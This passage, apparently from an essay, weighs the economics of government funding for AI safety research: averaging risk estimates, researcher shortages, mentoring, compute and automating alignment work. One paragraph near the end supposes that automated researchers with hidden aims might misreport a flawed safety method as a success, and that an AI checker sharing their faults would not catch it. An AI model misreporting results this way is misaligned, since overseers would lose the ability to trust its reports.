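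Uncertainty about the risk is not a good reason to ignore it. Suppose a finance minister thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 5%, and a small programme should be judged by that average because its expected benefit rises in proportion to the risk. The minister should therefore spend much more than someone who was sure of 0.1%, and about half as much as someone who was sure of 10%.

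The average can also give too much influence to whoever names the highest number. If the minister adds a third adviser who puts the risk at 90% and weights all three equally, the average rises from 5% to 33%. A government needs some reason to trust an adviser's judgment before basing its budget on it.

### Whether more money would buy more research

Even if the estimated benefit of safety research is large, spending on it will achieve little without enough people to do the work. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022, a number that has surely grown since. If each researcher costs $1 million a year, including compute, a $10 billion programme could employ 10,000 for a year, and one percent of American GDP could employ 290,000.

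A sudden increase in funding would mostly raise salaries. Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers cost $500,000 each, and a government doubles the field's budget from $500 million to $1 billion. If only 200 more qualified people can start within a year, spending per researcher would rise to about $833,000. Higher pay should attract more people in later years, so the same money would do more good if the budget grew slowly.

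Many people want to work on AI policy. More than 3,700 applied to a fellowship programme that now includes a group working on AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But these fellows develop policy proposals, and someone who can draft a good bill can't necessarily design a good interpretability experiment. The number of applicants is also weak evidence of how many would have done valuable work.

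The quality of the best rejected proposals is a much better guide to what extra money would buy than the total number of applications. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and can pay for 20. If the reviewers think that numbers 21 to 40 are nearly as good as the first 20, doubling the budget would nearly double the useful research. If quality drops sharply after number 15, the funder already has too much money. Public funders could publish reviewers' scores without naming the applicants, so that other governments and donors could use them too.

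Experienced researchers are probably harder to find than applicants. Resolution, despite its large grant, doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who can supervise others, and each trains two newcomers to that level over three years. If nobody leaves, the field would have 300 such researchers after three years and 900 after six. Money can pay for this growth but can't speed it up much, and supervisors get less of their own research done while they train others.

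If there is too little time to train newcomers, a funder could pay experienced people in neighbouring fields to switch. A computer security specialist may be able to contribute to monitoring within months.

Americans for Responsible Innovation sees reason for optimism in biotechnology, where it argues that funding from the National Institutes of Health, America's main public funder of medical research, increased innovation and patents without displacing private investment. It also notes that philanthropic funding for AI assurance is limited. The precedent is encouraging, but the group advocates for more federal money, and biology had many more trained scientists who could use larger grants.

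Money can be spent faster on compute than on hiring people. A university group with good ideas and too few chips could use a large grant almost at once. But if Gan's square-root formula is roughly right, each further increase in compute achieves less than the last, so a lab that already has plenty would gain little from a public subsidy for more.

### AI as a supply of researchers

AI systems could ease the shortage of researchers by doing some of the research. Growiec and Prettner describe the industry's main plan as building a series of automated researchers, each helping to train and supervise a slightly more capable successor. Anthropic says that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. If AI could do alignment research equally well, a government could buy more of it by renting chips, without waiting years for new scientists.

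Safety research is easiest to automate when a computer can score the result, as in AuditBench. Thousands of automated investigators like the one AuditBench used could cheaply test different tools, and the scores would show which tools worked best on planted behaviours.

Much of alignment research has no such answer key. If an AI proposes a reason why a future model will stay honest, somebody has to decide whether the reason is sound. Suppose a lab's agents produce 1,000 results a month and its scientists can carefully check 50. If the lab doubles the number of agents, it gets 2,000 results a month, but its scientists can still check only 50. The money spent on extra agents would do more good if it paid for more people to check results or for better ways of checking them.

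Automated researchers could also make the problem worse if they have hidden aims. An agent might report a flawed safety method as a success, either because it is rewarded for successes or because the flaw serves its aims. Having a second AI check the first helps only if the two don't share faults.

Automation could therefore greatly raise the return on public money, but mainly for research whose results are easy to verify. It could also speed up capability research, and companies have strong reasons to use it there first. To benefit, a government could fund test problems with known answers and let anyone's AI agents attempt them.

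Governments could learn about the returns to safety research by raising its funding in steps. A funder could accept the strongest proposals, reject the weakest and choose by lottery among those near the line. A few years later, reviewers who didn't know who had won the lottery could compare what the winners and losers had produced. The results would be noisy, but they would provide some evidence of the value of extra money, which none of the economic models can do.
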